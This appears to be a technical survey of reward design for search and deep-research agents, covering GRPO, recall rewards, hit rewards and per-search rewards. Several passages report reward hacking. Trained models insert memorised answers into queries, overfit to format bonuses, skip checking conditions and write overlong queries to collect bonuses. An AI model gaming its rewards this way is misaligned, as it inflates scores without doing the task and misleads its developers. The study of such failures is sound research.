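# Partial rewards for training search and deep-research agents: retrieved documents, covered evidence and report rubrics

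## How search agents are trained and why partial rewards are used

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing queries to a search engine over several turns and reading the results. A deep-research agent works the same way but produces a long, cited report instead of a short answer. Developers train both largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest rule scores only the final answer. That score carries very little information about the searches that led to the answer, so researchers have tried partial rewards, which give credit for progress or for parts of a successful result, whether or not the whole task succeeds.

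Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents once and then writes an answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes newer systems in which the model itself decides when to search, how to phrase the query and how to use the results in its reasoning. Early versions relied on hand-written prompts or on imitating recorded searches, and good recordings are expensive to make. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model on questions with known answers, without recorded searches.

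### The search loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this loop that later studies treat as a reference. The model first reasons in writing about what it knows and what it lacks. If it needs a fact, it writes a query between two special markers. The software then pauses the model, runs the query and adds the top three passages to the text. The model continues with more reasoning, another query or a final answer. *Search-R1* allowed at most four such actions per question and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One complete attempt, including all reasoning, queries, retrieved text and the final answer, is called a trajectory or a rollout.

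One of the paper's example questions asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The trained agent searched for the perfume and read that it was Britney Spears's. It then searched for her birthplace, found McComb, Mississippi, ran one more search to check the town, and answered correctly. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

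This is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer depends on linking facts from more than one document. Each link is a hop. The order of the hops matters because an agent can't write the query about Spears's birthplace until it learns that the perfume is hers. A single retrieval using the original question therefore often misses some of the facts needed.

Three sets of multi-hop questions come up again and again in this research:

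- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has about 113,000 Wikipedia-based questions and marks the sentences that support each answer. Its questions take two hops.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA has questions of two to four hops, with the supporting facts spread over two to four paragraphs, according to *Locate Then Ask* (2022).
- MuSiQue also runs from two to four hops. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, call it the hardest multi-hop set in the evaluations of the earlier search-agent papers.

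The marked evidence is useful for training as well as testing. A gold document is one marked in the dataset as containing evidence for the answer, and a program can check whether an agent retrieved it.

### Marking the final answer

Exact match is the stricter of the two usual marks for a short answer. It is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, after a clean-up that typically removes capitals, punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives credit for overlapping words. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

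$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" has $P = 1$ and $R = 1/2$, so its F1 is 2/3 while its exact match is 0. "Houston" scores 0 on both. "Jackson, Mississippi" is also wrong, but its F1 is 1/2.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Search-R1 rewards only an exact match and gives no credit for searching, finding the right page or formatting. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.431 exact match over seven question sets, compared with 0.304 for the same family of models with one-shot retrieval and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. The model also searched more often as training went on, without being rewarded directly for it.

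A trajectory mixes words the model wrote with passages the search engine returned, and an ordinary update would push the model to imitate both. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, so the model still reads it but the update covers only the model's own words. Without the mask, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

According to *KnowGPO* (2026), most systems still train on a binary reward given at the end of the trajectory.

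### When every attempt fails

The trouble with that signal is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same question and scores each one against the others. If trajectory $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

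A positive advantage makes the words of that trajectory more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. (The headline Search-R1 figures come from an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards. GRPO does without that network and is much cheaper, though in the Search-R1 experiments it was less stable and the same 7-billion-parameter model reached only 0.350.)

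Suppose an agent produces five trajectories for a question and only one ends in the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The successful trajectory has an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = 2$, and each of the others has an advantage of $-0.5$.

Suppose a harder question needs three documents and all five trajectories answer it wrongly. One found two of the documents and then guessed, while the other four found nothing useful. All five rewards are 0, so their mean and standard deviation are also 0. The numerator is therefore 0 for every trajectory, and practical versions of the formula add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, so none of the five trajectories affects the model, including the one that found two of the documents.

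In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this an all-fail group. Long trajectories make such groups common. For example, if an agent completes each hop with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it answers a two-hop question 49% of the time and an eight-hop question about 6% of the time. The chance that all five attempts fail is then about 3% for the two-hop question and about 74% for the eight-hop question. Sampling sixteen attempts instead of five would take more than three times the compute and still leave 39% of the eight-hop groups with no success. Real hops are not independent, but *SearchEyes* (2026) also reports that the chance of a correct answer falls sharply with the number of hops.

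Measurements from actual training are in the same range. In *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), every attempt received the same reward in about 66% of the groups. The agents' searches are long, averaging 47.7 search calls in the GRPO-style version, and a trajectory can also fail by timing out or exceeding a length limit. The 66% also includes any groups in which every attempt succeeded.

One response is to discard the uninformative groups. *DAPO* (2025) drops questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both successes and failures. This avoids wasted computation, and adding it raised the score on a competition mathematics exam from 42 to 50. But it doesn't help the model learn from the hardest questions, which are at the edge of what it can do. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size almost guarantees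 that these questions drop out of training.

Mixed groups have a milder version of the same problem. GRPO in its usual form assigns the same advantage to every word the model wrote in a trajectory. *PBSD* (2026) criticises this as too coarse for long searches, where some turns help a great deal and others not at all. If a sixth trajectory had answered the three-document question correctly, the near miss would have received a negative advantage, and the update would have discouraged its two good searches along with its bad guess.

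Hou and colleagues offer some evidence that failed trajectories are worth learning from. When every trajectory in a group fails, a stronger model picks a point in one of them and writes several short continuations. The model in training tries to finish the search from each continuation, then learns from the continuations that led to success. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web-style searching, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 29.3%, compared with 20.2% under plain GRPO. The stronger model's help accounts for some of the gain, but imitating its complete solutions and then running GRPO reached only 26.7%. This suggests that the early part of a failed search is often good enough to build on.

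A smaller change is to keep grading only the answer but give partial credit for it. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters on MuSiQue with three different rewards and three random seeds each, holding everything else fixed. Exact match alone gave an average of 0.271 on the held-out tests, token F1 gave 0.305, and token F1 with a small floor for well-formed answers gave 0.307. Exact match was the worst reward even for producing exact matches. The proposed explanation is that F1 can give wrong answers different scores, so GRPO has some variation in reward to learn from. They did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so this remains a guess. They also note that an earlier study of larger models found the reverse, as those models stopped giving answers at all under a plain F1 reward.

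F1 is also zero in the three-document example if the guess shares no words with the reference. To give credit for the two documents, the scoring rule must be based on more than the answer.

### What partial rewards measure

The rewards in the rest of the literature fall into three families, according to what goes into the score.

Some partial rewards are based on the documents the agent retrieves. For the perfume question, the gold documents might be the encyclopedia articles on Curious and on Britney Spears. A reward can give credit for retrieving either one, or for evidence coverage, the fraction of the needed documents that the trajectory has found. A program can check this by comparing document identifiers, which takes little computation and is hard to dispute. However, the check doesn't show whether the model understood or used the article, and it gives too little credit to an agent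 that found the same fact on a page not marked as gold.

Other partial rewards score the facts the agent has established, wherever it found them. In this example, those facts are that Curious is Spears's perfume and that she comes from McComb. This is closer to what a reader cares about, but the same fact can be worded in many ways, so checking it often requires a judge model, a language model that decides whether a text satisfies a criterion.

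The remaining type of reward scores the finished report. For example, a request to compare how cities prepare for heatwaves has no reference answer, so the reward comes from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for that question.

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the training tasks for ChatGPT's deep research ranged from ones with checkable answers to open-ended ones with rubrics. For both kinds of task, a model that reasons step by step graded the responses against the reference answer or the rubric.

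### Proxies and reward hacking

Every reward in this field is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that training maximises in place of what the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the proxy without improving what it stands for. The model need not intend this, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that does not serve the developers' goal.

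A correct final answer is itself a proxy for good research. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) found that an agent trained on outcome reward alone tended to settle on an answer using the last few hops of the question, without checking the other conditions. On questions that all the compared agents solved, it cited fewer web pages and satisfied fewer checklist items than a baseline trained only to imitate recorded searches. The outcome reward could not discourage this because it depended only on the final answers, which were correct.

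Partial rewards add further proxies, and even simple ones can go wrong. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a small reward for using the search markers correctly, even when the answer was wrong. With GRPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score from 0.350 to 0.420. When they made the reward too large, training converged faster but the final model was worse, which they attributed to overfitting to the format. Jayadas and colleagues saw something similar in their training logs for one seed, where, of the three rewards, the one with a floor for well-formed answers reached the highest score but the lowest peak rate of exact matches.

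DAPO avoids a learned reward model for this reason and instead uses a rule to check the answer. This is possible for mathematics and short factual questions, but mostly not for long reports.

Under GRPO, keeping a partial reward small relative to the reward for a correct answer does not make it safe. If the one trajectory that found two documents, among the five failed trajectories in the earlier example, receives 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantages are 2 and $-0.5$, the same as when one trajectory had answered correctly. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the partial reward. In a group with some correct answers, the 0.1 would hardly matter, but on the hardest questions, where no attempt succeeds, the partial reward alone determines what the model learns.

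## Document recall as the reward for rewriting search queries

Rewards for retrieving documents are older than search agents. They began with systems that only rewrote a person's query to get better results from a search engine. The person then read the results themselves, so scoring the retrieved documents was enough to evaluate the whole task.

### Choosing the words of a query

A search engine that matches words misses a relevant document when its author and the searcher use different vocabulary. An established remedy, pseudo-relevance feedback, runs the original query, assumes that the first results are relevant, and adds some of their words to the query. Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to choose the words instead. One training step works as follows:

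1. The system runs the original query and collects candidate words from the query and the results.
2. The network gives each candidate a probability, based on the query and the words around the candidate.
3. The system draws a random selection of candidates according to these probabilities and joins them into a new query.
4. The search engine runs the new query, and a program computes the share of the gold documents that appear in the first 40 results. This share is the reward $R$.

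A second network predicts the reward in advance, and training depends on how far the real reward differs from this prediction, $\bar R$. If $T$ is the set of selected words and $P(t \mid q_0)$ is the probability of word $t$ given the original query $q_0$, training minimises

$$(R - \bar R) \sum_{t \in T} -\log P(t \mid q_0).$$

Training makes every word in the new query more likely when the query does better than predicted, and less likely when it does worse. This requires no hand-written examples of good queries and no access to the search engine's inner workings.

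The reward credits every word in a query, including the useless ones. The trained network often selected words such as "the", which Nogueira and Cho attribute to the reward not penalising neutral terms. A variant that picked words one at a time, taking its earlier picks into account, produced queries averaging 15 words instead of 47, with slightly lower recall.

### Recall at K

The reward in step 4 is recall at $K$, with $K = 40$. If $D_K$ is the set of the first $K$ results and $D^*$ the set of gold documents, then

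$$R@K = \frac{|D_K \cap D^*|}{|D^*|}.$$

Suppose a question has four gold documents, and a query returns three of them in its first ten results, at ranks 2, 5 and 9. Recall at 10 is 3/4, and recall at 5 is 2/4. Precision at $K$ divides by the number of results instead, so precision at 10 is 3/10.

Moving the three documents up to ranks 1, 2 and 3 changes neither figure at 10, but it raises average precision. Average precision is the sum of the precision values at each rank where a gold document appears, divided by the number of gold documents. It is $(1/2 + 2/5 + 3/9)/4 \approx 0.31$ for the first ordering and $(1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75$ for the second. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives a document less credit the further down the list it appears.

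Recall suits a system meant to miss as few relevant documents as possible. It ignores the order of the first $K$ results and doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. That matters little to a person willing to look through 40 titles, but an agent like Search-R1, which reads only the top three passages for each query, would never see a gold document at rank 30. Recall also depends on the labels, since a relevant document that nobody marked as gold earns no reward.

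### What the trained rewriter gained

Nogueira and Cho tested the method on three datasets whose labels came from existing material, without new annotation. The table gives recall at 40 as a percentage.

| Dataset | Query | Gold documents (average number) | Original query | Trained rewriter | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-CAR | Wikipedia article title plus section title | Paragraphs of that section (3.6) | 43.6 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
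| Jeopardy | Quiz-show clue | Wikipedia article named after the answer (1) | 23.4 | 33.7 | 42.4 |
| Microsoft Academic | Title of a paper | Papers it cites (17.9) | 12.9 | 15.1 | 24.6 |

The relative gains over the original query were 10%, 44% and 17%. Nogueira and Cho report gains of 5 to 20% over stronger baselines. The rewriter beat its closest competitor, a network trained to label each word as useful or not according to its effect when added alone, by 6 to 8%. Precision and average precision also rose, although the reward included neither.

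The words a network added depended on which documents counted as gold in training. For the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the network trained on quiz clues added proper nouns such as "Tunxis", which might be answers. The network trained on citations added "library" and "arts center", which cover different aspects of the college.

The last column estimates how much better a rewriter could do. Nogueira and Cho split the test questions into small sets, such as 100 questions each, trained a separate model on each set until its reward stopped rising, and averaged the final rewards. Each model can memorise which words work because it is tested on the same questions it was trained on. They call the result a conservative upper bound because these models may still have missed better queries. By this estimate, the ordinary rewriter achieved about a third of the possible gain on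 TREC-CAR, half on Jeopardy and a fifth on Microsoft Academic.

Rewriting a query more than once brought no significant improvement, probably because these tasks, unlike multi-hop questions, require only one good list of documents.

### Other measures, and a reward without searching

Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018), in *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, tried four alternatives to recall as the reward, including rank-sensitive measures such as average precision and NDCG. The results were similar to those from recall at 40 or slightly worse.

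Their full system used ten rewriters, each trained on a separate random part of the data, and a model that merged and re-ranked the ten lists of results. On TREC-CAR, it raised recall at 40 from 27.5 for the original query to 36.7, a relative gain of a third. NDCG rose only from 27.4 to 29.5, probably because most of the extra relevant documents were low in the list.

A better re-ranker improved the order of the retrieved documents far more than the trained rewriters did. With BERT, a pretrained language model, as the re-ranker, the trained rewriters reached an average precision of 36.4 on TREC-CAR, up from about 14. Ordinary pseudo-relevance feedback with the same re-ranker scored 35.5, so the trained rewriters added about one point.

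Recall has a practical cost too, because every training step needs a search. Nogueira and Cho's best model took eight to ten days to train. Wang, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval*, avoided searching during training with the reward

$$r = \lambda\, r^{F_1} + (1 - \lambda)\, r^{QPP}.$$

Here $F_1$ measures the word overlap between the new query and a reference rewrite, not between an answer and a reference answer. The references were other real queries that shared a relevant document with the original. Query performance prediction (QPP) estimates how well a query will work. The best predictor averaged the scores of the query's words, where a word scores high if it is common in the collection but concentrated in relatively few documents. Its rank correlation with the actual NDCG was 0.38 across 172 rewrites of 43 test queries.

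This was a weak signal to optimise. The trained system rewrote "rsa definition key" as "what is the rsa of before", and 35 of the 43 test rewrites began with "what is". Even combined with the original query, the rewrites raised NDCG only from 0.546 to 0.547, which was not significant. Wang and colleagues suspect the phrasing was repetitive because the system lacked pretrained word representations, but the reward also did not require a query to make sense or to find anything.

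### Language models that write queries

By 2025, researchers could start from a language model that already wrote fluent queries. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reason briefly and then write one query. The reward is the sum of a retrieval score and a smaller-scope check on the output format. For medical literature searches, the retrieval score rises with recall in steps:

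| Recall | Retrieval reward |
|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 5.0 |
| 0.5 to below 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 to below 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 to below 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 to below 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 to below 0.1 | 0.1 |
| below 0.05 | −3.5 |

One test question concerns the drug desmopressin and blood transfusions around surgery, and has 27 gold studies. A query that joined the parts of the question with "OR" found none of them in the first 3,000 results, so its reward would be −3.5. A short query by GPT-4o found four, and this recall of 0.15 would give a reward of 0.5. A query by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that added synonyms found 20. Its recall of 0.74 would already give the maximum reward of 5.0, so finding the remaining seven would not increase it.

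The gold documents were studies cited in systematic reviews, and the model trained against the live search engines of PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. Recall in the first 3,000 results reached 65.1% for publications and 63.2% for clinical trials. The best earlier system, a larger model trained to imitate reference queries, had reached 24.7% and 32.1%. This is strong evidence that a recall reward can teach a model to use a particular search engine. A cut-off this deep suits systematic reviews, where researchers screen long lists, but recall at that depth is weak evidence about the first page of results.

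For factual questions, DeepRetrieval based the reward on the rank of the first passage containing the reference answer as a string, rather than on gold documents. A model can get a high reward by putting the answer in the query. For the perfume question, it could search for "Britney Spears McComb Mississippi" if it had already memorized the town. Jiang and colleagues had another model find such answers in the queries and remove them. They report the rate of inserted answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as 41.5% in one place and 56.9% in another, and retrieval performance dropped sharply without them. They describe inserting answers as adapting to the dataset. Searching for a memorized answer can be a sensible way to check it, but it gives the model no practice in finding information it hasn't memorized.

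### Rewarding documents that help an answerer

Recall and answer match both leave open whether a reader could use the documents. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, therefore trained a searcher on what its documents did for a separate answering model, which stayed frozen, meaning that training never changed it. The 7-billion-parameter searcher starts with the results for the original question. It then writes queries, selects up to three useful documents per round and decides when to stop. The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is

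$$\text{GBR}(Q) = \text{Acc}(G(Q, D_{s3}), A) - \text{Acc}(G(Q, D_{RAG}), A),$$

where $G$ is the frozen answerer, $A$ the reference answer, $D_{s3}$ the searcher's documents and $D_{RAG}$ the top three results for the original question. Acc is 1 if the response contains the reference answer or a judge model accepts it, and 0 otherwise.

The training set includes only questions that the answerer gets wrong with the ordinary results, so the second term is always 0. The reward is therefore 1 if the new documents lead to a correct answer and 0 if they don't. It measures usefulness more directly than recall does, but it gives no credit for finding two of three documents.

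The table gives average accuracy over six question sets when different frozen models answer from the same kinds of documents.

| Frozen answerer | Plain retrieval | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

The searcher trained on about 2,400 questions, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1, but selecting those 2,400 required first running the answerer on a pool of about 170,000. On MuSiQue, the hardest multi-hop set, all three answerers scored about three to four points higher with Search-R1's documents.

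Jiang and colleagues argue that measures such as recall and NDCG are disconnected from answer quality. They compared their system, s3, with DeepRetrieval, but the result doesn't settle this because the two systems used different search engines. With Claude 3 Haiku answering, s3 scored 58.9 and DeepRetrieval scored 52.3. Compared with plain retrieval on each system's own engine, DeepRetrieval gained 8.2 points and s3 gained 7.8.

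How the answer was scored had a clearer effect. Training the searcher on exact match gave 50.5, below plain retrieval, because the frozen answerer tends to write full sentences, which almost never match exactly. A reward based on another model's answers also depends on that model's ability. In 2018, Nogueira and colleagues trained query rewriters using a frozen answerer's F1 as the reward. This raised a weak answerer from 34.6 to 49.0, but BERT stayed at 69.1.

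### When the query writer also answers

A search agent does both jobs and, as *SAGE* (2026) describes, is usually trained with a single exact-match reward for its final answer. Adding recall to this reward creates two difficulties that don't arise when training a query rewriter.

The first is that recall no longer measures the whole task. An agent can retrieve the articles on Curious and on Britney Spears, answer "Houston" and still have perfect recall. It can also answer "McComb" from memory with a recall of zero. But if only the answer is rewarded, scores can improve without the searching getting better. In the s3 experiments, Search-R1's 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.6 on exact match when it wrote its own answers, while a frozen model of the same size scored only 17.3 with the same documents. Under the more lenient marking, the frozen model scored slightly higher, at 54.0 to 52.7.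 Much of what Search-R1 learned about answering was probably the short format that exact match requires.

The second difficulty is dividing credit among several queries. Suppose an agent's first query finds the article on Curious, its second finds nothing useful and its third finds the article on Spears. If the agent gets a single reward for recall over the whole trajectory, training encourages the useless second query as much as the other two, just as Nogueira and Cho's reward encouraged "the". Scoring each query separately would fix that, but it would give the third query all the credit for the Spears article, even though that query depended on the first.

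## Rewarding a search that finds a gold document

The simplest way to add retrieval to a search agent's reward is a hit reward, a fixed bonus for a trajectory that retrieves at least one relevant document. If $D$ is the set of documents retrieved over the whole trajectory, then

$$h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } d \in D \text{ passes a relevance test,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

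and the agent receives $\lambda h$ in addition to its reward for the answer, where $\lambda$ is a small weight. Unlike recall, the hit reward is the same for one gold document as for all of them.

Researchers commonly use one of three relevance tests:

- Answer match checks whether the reference answer appears as a string in the retrieved text.
- Title match checks whether a retrieved document has the same title as one marked as evidence in the dataset.
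- Text similarity measures how much wording a retrieved document shares with the marked evidence. It usually gives a score between 0 and 1, so it can reward a near miss.

Answer match is the easiest to apply because it needs only questions and answers. The other two need a dataset with marked evidence, such as HotpotQA or MuSiQue.

### What answer match gets wrong

The table applies two of the tests to passages that an agent might retrieve for the perfume question, whose answer is McComb.

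| Retrieved passage | Helps with the question | Answer match | Title match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article on Curious, naming Britney Spears | Yes | No | Yes |
| Encyclopedia article on Britney Spears | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encyclopedia article on Bo Diddley, a musician also born in McComb | No | Yes | No |
| Magazine profile of Spears that gives her birthplace | Yes | Yes | No |

The article on Curious is a bridge document. It supplies the name the agent needs for its next query but doesn't contain the answer, so answer match gives it no credit. Answer match does credit the article on Bo Diddley, which is useless here. Title match gets both of these right but misses the magazine profile. Text similarity could wrongly credit an article on another of Spears's perfumes, because it would share a lot of wording with the article on Curious.

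In a real example from Jin and colleagues, an agent had to name the American animator whose style the French film *Delicatessen* follows. The reference answer is Terry Gilliam. The agent retrieved a passage that mentions Gilliam as the film's presenter in North America, and answered with his name. The passage passes answer match, although presenting a film is not evidence of its style.

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how often answer match misses good evidence by applying it to the marked supporting documents of 90,447 HotpotQA questions, taking all the documents for a question together. Answer match failed on 3.61% of the questions, but on only 0.04% after yes/no questions were removed. Yes/no questions make up about 6% of HotpotQA, and a reader infers their answers from the text instead of finding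 them written there. These figures imply that roughly two-fifths of the yes/no questions still passed, probably because a plain string test matches "no" inside words such as "know".

This check is reassuring about complete sets of evidence, but it does not cover the two errors in the table. A set of documents passes even if the bridge document would fail by itself, and the audit did not count passages that mention an answer without supporting it.

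### A bonus for wrong answers

Jin and colleagues tested a hit reward based on answer match, in the same series of experiments as their format reward. They paid the bonus only when the final answer was wrong, so that a failed trajectory could still earn something for a good search. With $\lambda_f$ as the weight for format and $\lambda_r$ as the weight for retrieval, the full reward is:

| Final answer | Format | Answer in retrieved text | Reward |
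|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Yes or no | $1$ |
| Correct | Invalid | Yes or no | $1 - \lambda_f$ |
| Wrong | Valid | Yes | $\lambda_f + \lambda_r$ |
| Wrong | Valid | No | $\lambda_f$ |
| Wrong | Invalid | Yes or no | $0$ |

They set $\lambda_f$ to 0.2 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for a 7-billion-parameter one. They tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for $\lambda_r$ and kept 0.1, which worked best for both models. A well-formatted wrong answer from the larger model therefore earned 0.5 with a hit and 0.4 without one.

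Under GRPO, the effect of this bonus depends on the rest of the group. Suppose the larger model makes five well-formatted attempts, of which one is correct, one is wrong after a hit, and three are wrong without a hit. Without the bonus, each wrong attempt has an advantage of $-0.5$. With the bonus, the wrong attempt with a hit has $-0.17$ and the other three wrong attempts have $-0.60$, so training still discourages the search that got the hit, but less. If all five attempts are wrong, the bonus alone determines the advantages, as in the earlier all-fail example.

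Both models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, and on HotpotQA. The table gives average exact match over seven question sets. The runs without the bonus still included the format reward.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval bonus | With retrieval bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
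| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus lowered the average in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the other. The smaller model under PPO had the largest drop and scored lower on all seven sets. Larger values of $\lambda_r$ made the results even worse. One possible reason is that, with the 7-billion-parameter model's format weight, a $\lambda_r$ of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.7 for a wrong answer after a hit, but only 0.6 for a correct answer with a formatting error.

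### Does the outcome reward already teach searching?

Jin and colleagues suggest that the bonus is unnecessary because an agent that finds the right text is already more likely to answer correctly and earn the outcome reward. They add that answer match may pull the agent away from search paths it would otherwise have learned.

Another of their experiments partly supports this. When they trained an agent with a search engine that returned random passages, the agent quickly stopped searching. An agent trained with a weak keyword engine learned to search more often. The reward for correct answers clearly affects how much an agent searches. But the agent with random passages still averaged 0.241 exact match, more than half of the 0.430 reached with the best engine, so an agent can earn much of the outcome reward from memory.

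Liu and colleagues measured retrieval in their reproduction of Search-R1. For a 3-billion-parameter model, outcome-only training raised average exact match from 14.0% to 37.4%, but the share of questions for which the agent retrieved text containing the answer rose only from 43.0% to 45.8%. That share fell from 25.8% to 21.9% on MuSiQue, and from 35.2% to 19.2% on Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions. Much of the gain in exact match probably came from better answer formatting, since their figures imply that accuracy under more lenient marking rose only from about 32% to 39%. Retrieval improved more in a 30-billion-parameter model, where the share rose from 57.2% to 65.1%.

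They also derived when GRPO favours trajectories with a hit. Let a group have $n$ trajectories, with a share $p$ that retrieved the answer text, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rewards. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the advantages of the trajectories with a hit add up to

$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{hit}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no hit}).$$

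Suppose three of five trajectories retrieve the answer text, but only one of them answers correctly, and one of the other two guesses correctly from memory. Then $\Delta = 1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$ and $\sigma \approx 0.49$, so the total for the three trajectories with a hit is about $-0.41$. Training on the outcome alone would, on balance, discourage the trajectories that found the answer. It encourages finding the answer text only when the model answers correctly more often with it than without it.

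This makes Jin and colleagues' explanation doubtful for small models, which misread evidence more often. Jayadas and colleagues found with their 0.8-billion-parameter model that the kind of outcome reward matters too.

Liu and colleagues then used answer match to adjust the advantage of individual words by at most 10%, leaving the reward unchanged. Searches up to the first hit received slightly more credit and later searches slightly less. Wrong answers after a hit were penalised more, and correct answers received slightly less credit if the agent had failed to retrieve available evidence for them. For the 3-billion-parameter model, average exact match rose from 37.4% to 43.1%, and the share of questions with a hit rose from 45.8% to 64.7%. Without the distinction between searches before and after the first hit, the figures were 40.3% and 53.8%. Answer match is a crude signal, but it can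 help when used to credit the searches that led to a hit.

Jin and colleagues' design could not show this, because their bonus changed the reward for the whole trajectory. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) treats what to reward and which search to credit as separate variables. Jin and colleagues also reported answer scores but not whether the bonus led to more hits, so it's unclear whether searching failed to improve or better searching failed to produce better answers. They did not try title match on HotpotQA, where bridge documents would have counted, and did not report how much results varied between random seeds. The experiment is good evidence against one particular bonus, but later experiments that rewarded coverage of all the needed evidence had more favourable results.

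### Rewarding each search for what it adds

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, gave each search its own reward, based on text similarity to the gold documents. The calculation for search number $t$ works as follows:

1. For each gold document $i$, the program finds the most similar document among the new results. This similarity, $c_i^t$, is higher when the two documents share more words, and rare words count for more.
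2. It compares $c_i^t$ with $m_i$, the best similarity to that gold document in any earlier search, and counts only the improvement.
3. It averages the improvements over the $n$ gold documents to get the gain $G^t$.
4. It subtracts a redundancy penalty $P^t$, the share of the new results that an earlier search had already returned.

The reward for the search is therefore

$$r^t = G^t - P^t, \qquad G^t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i^t - m_i,\, 0).$$

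Suppose the first search for the perfume question returns passages whose highest similarity is 0.8 to the article on Curious and 0.2 to the article on Spears. The gain is $(0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5$, with no penalty. A second search that returns the same three passages gains nothing and has a penalty of 1. If the second search instead finds a passage with a similarity of 0.9 to the article on Spears, its gain is $(0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35$. But if one of its three results is a repeat, the penalty is 0.33 and the reward is about 0.02.

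The gains over a whole trajectory can't add up to more than 1, so an agent can't collect more by finding the same document again. The penalties have no limit, and a useful search can end up with a negative reward if it returns one new passage and two the agent has already retrieved.

The program gives the reward at the last word of each search. PPO also takes later rewards into account when it evaluates earlier words, so the search that finds Curious can get some of the credit for the search that finds Spears. Giving the reward only once per search also matters. In an ablation from *IG-Search* (2026), which also rewards individual searches, the model began writing abnormally long queries, which accumulated larger bonuses but retrieved worse results.

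StepSearch combines these rewards with token F1 for the final answer and a bonus for queries that resemble reference queries written with GPT-4o's help. The table shows average exact match on four multi-hop question sets. The query bonus is included only in the 7-billion-parameter runs, not the 3-billion-parameter ones.

| Rewards for each search | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
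| None | 0.324 | 0.180 |
| Gain only | 0.315 | 0.298 |
| Redundancy penalty only | 0.340 | 0.190 |
| Both | 0.362 | 0.300 |

The gain term accounts for nearly all of the smaller model's improvement. It didn't help the larger model by itself, and the penalty helped that model more. This fits the idea that a larger model already gets more of its search training from the outcome reward, though one comparison at each size can't establish that.

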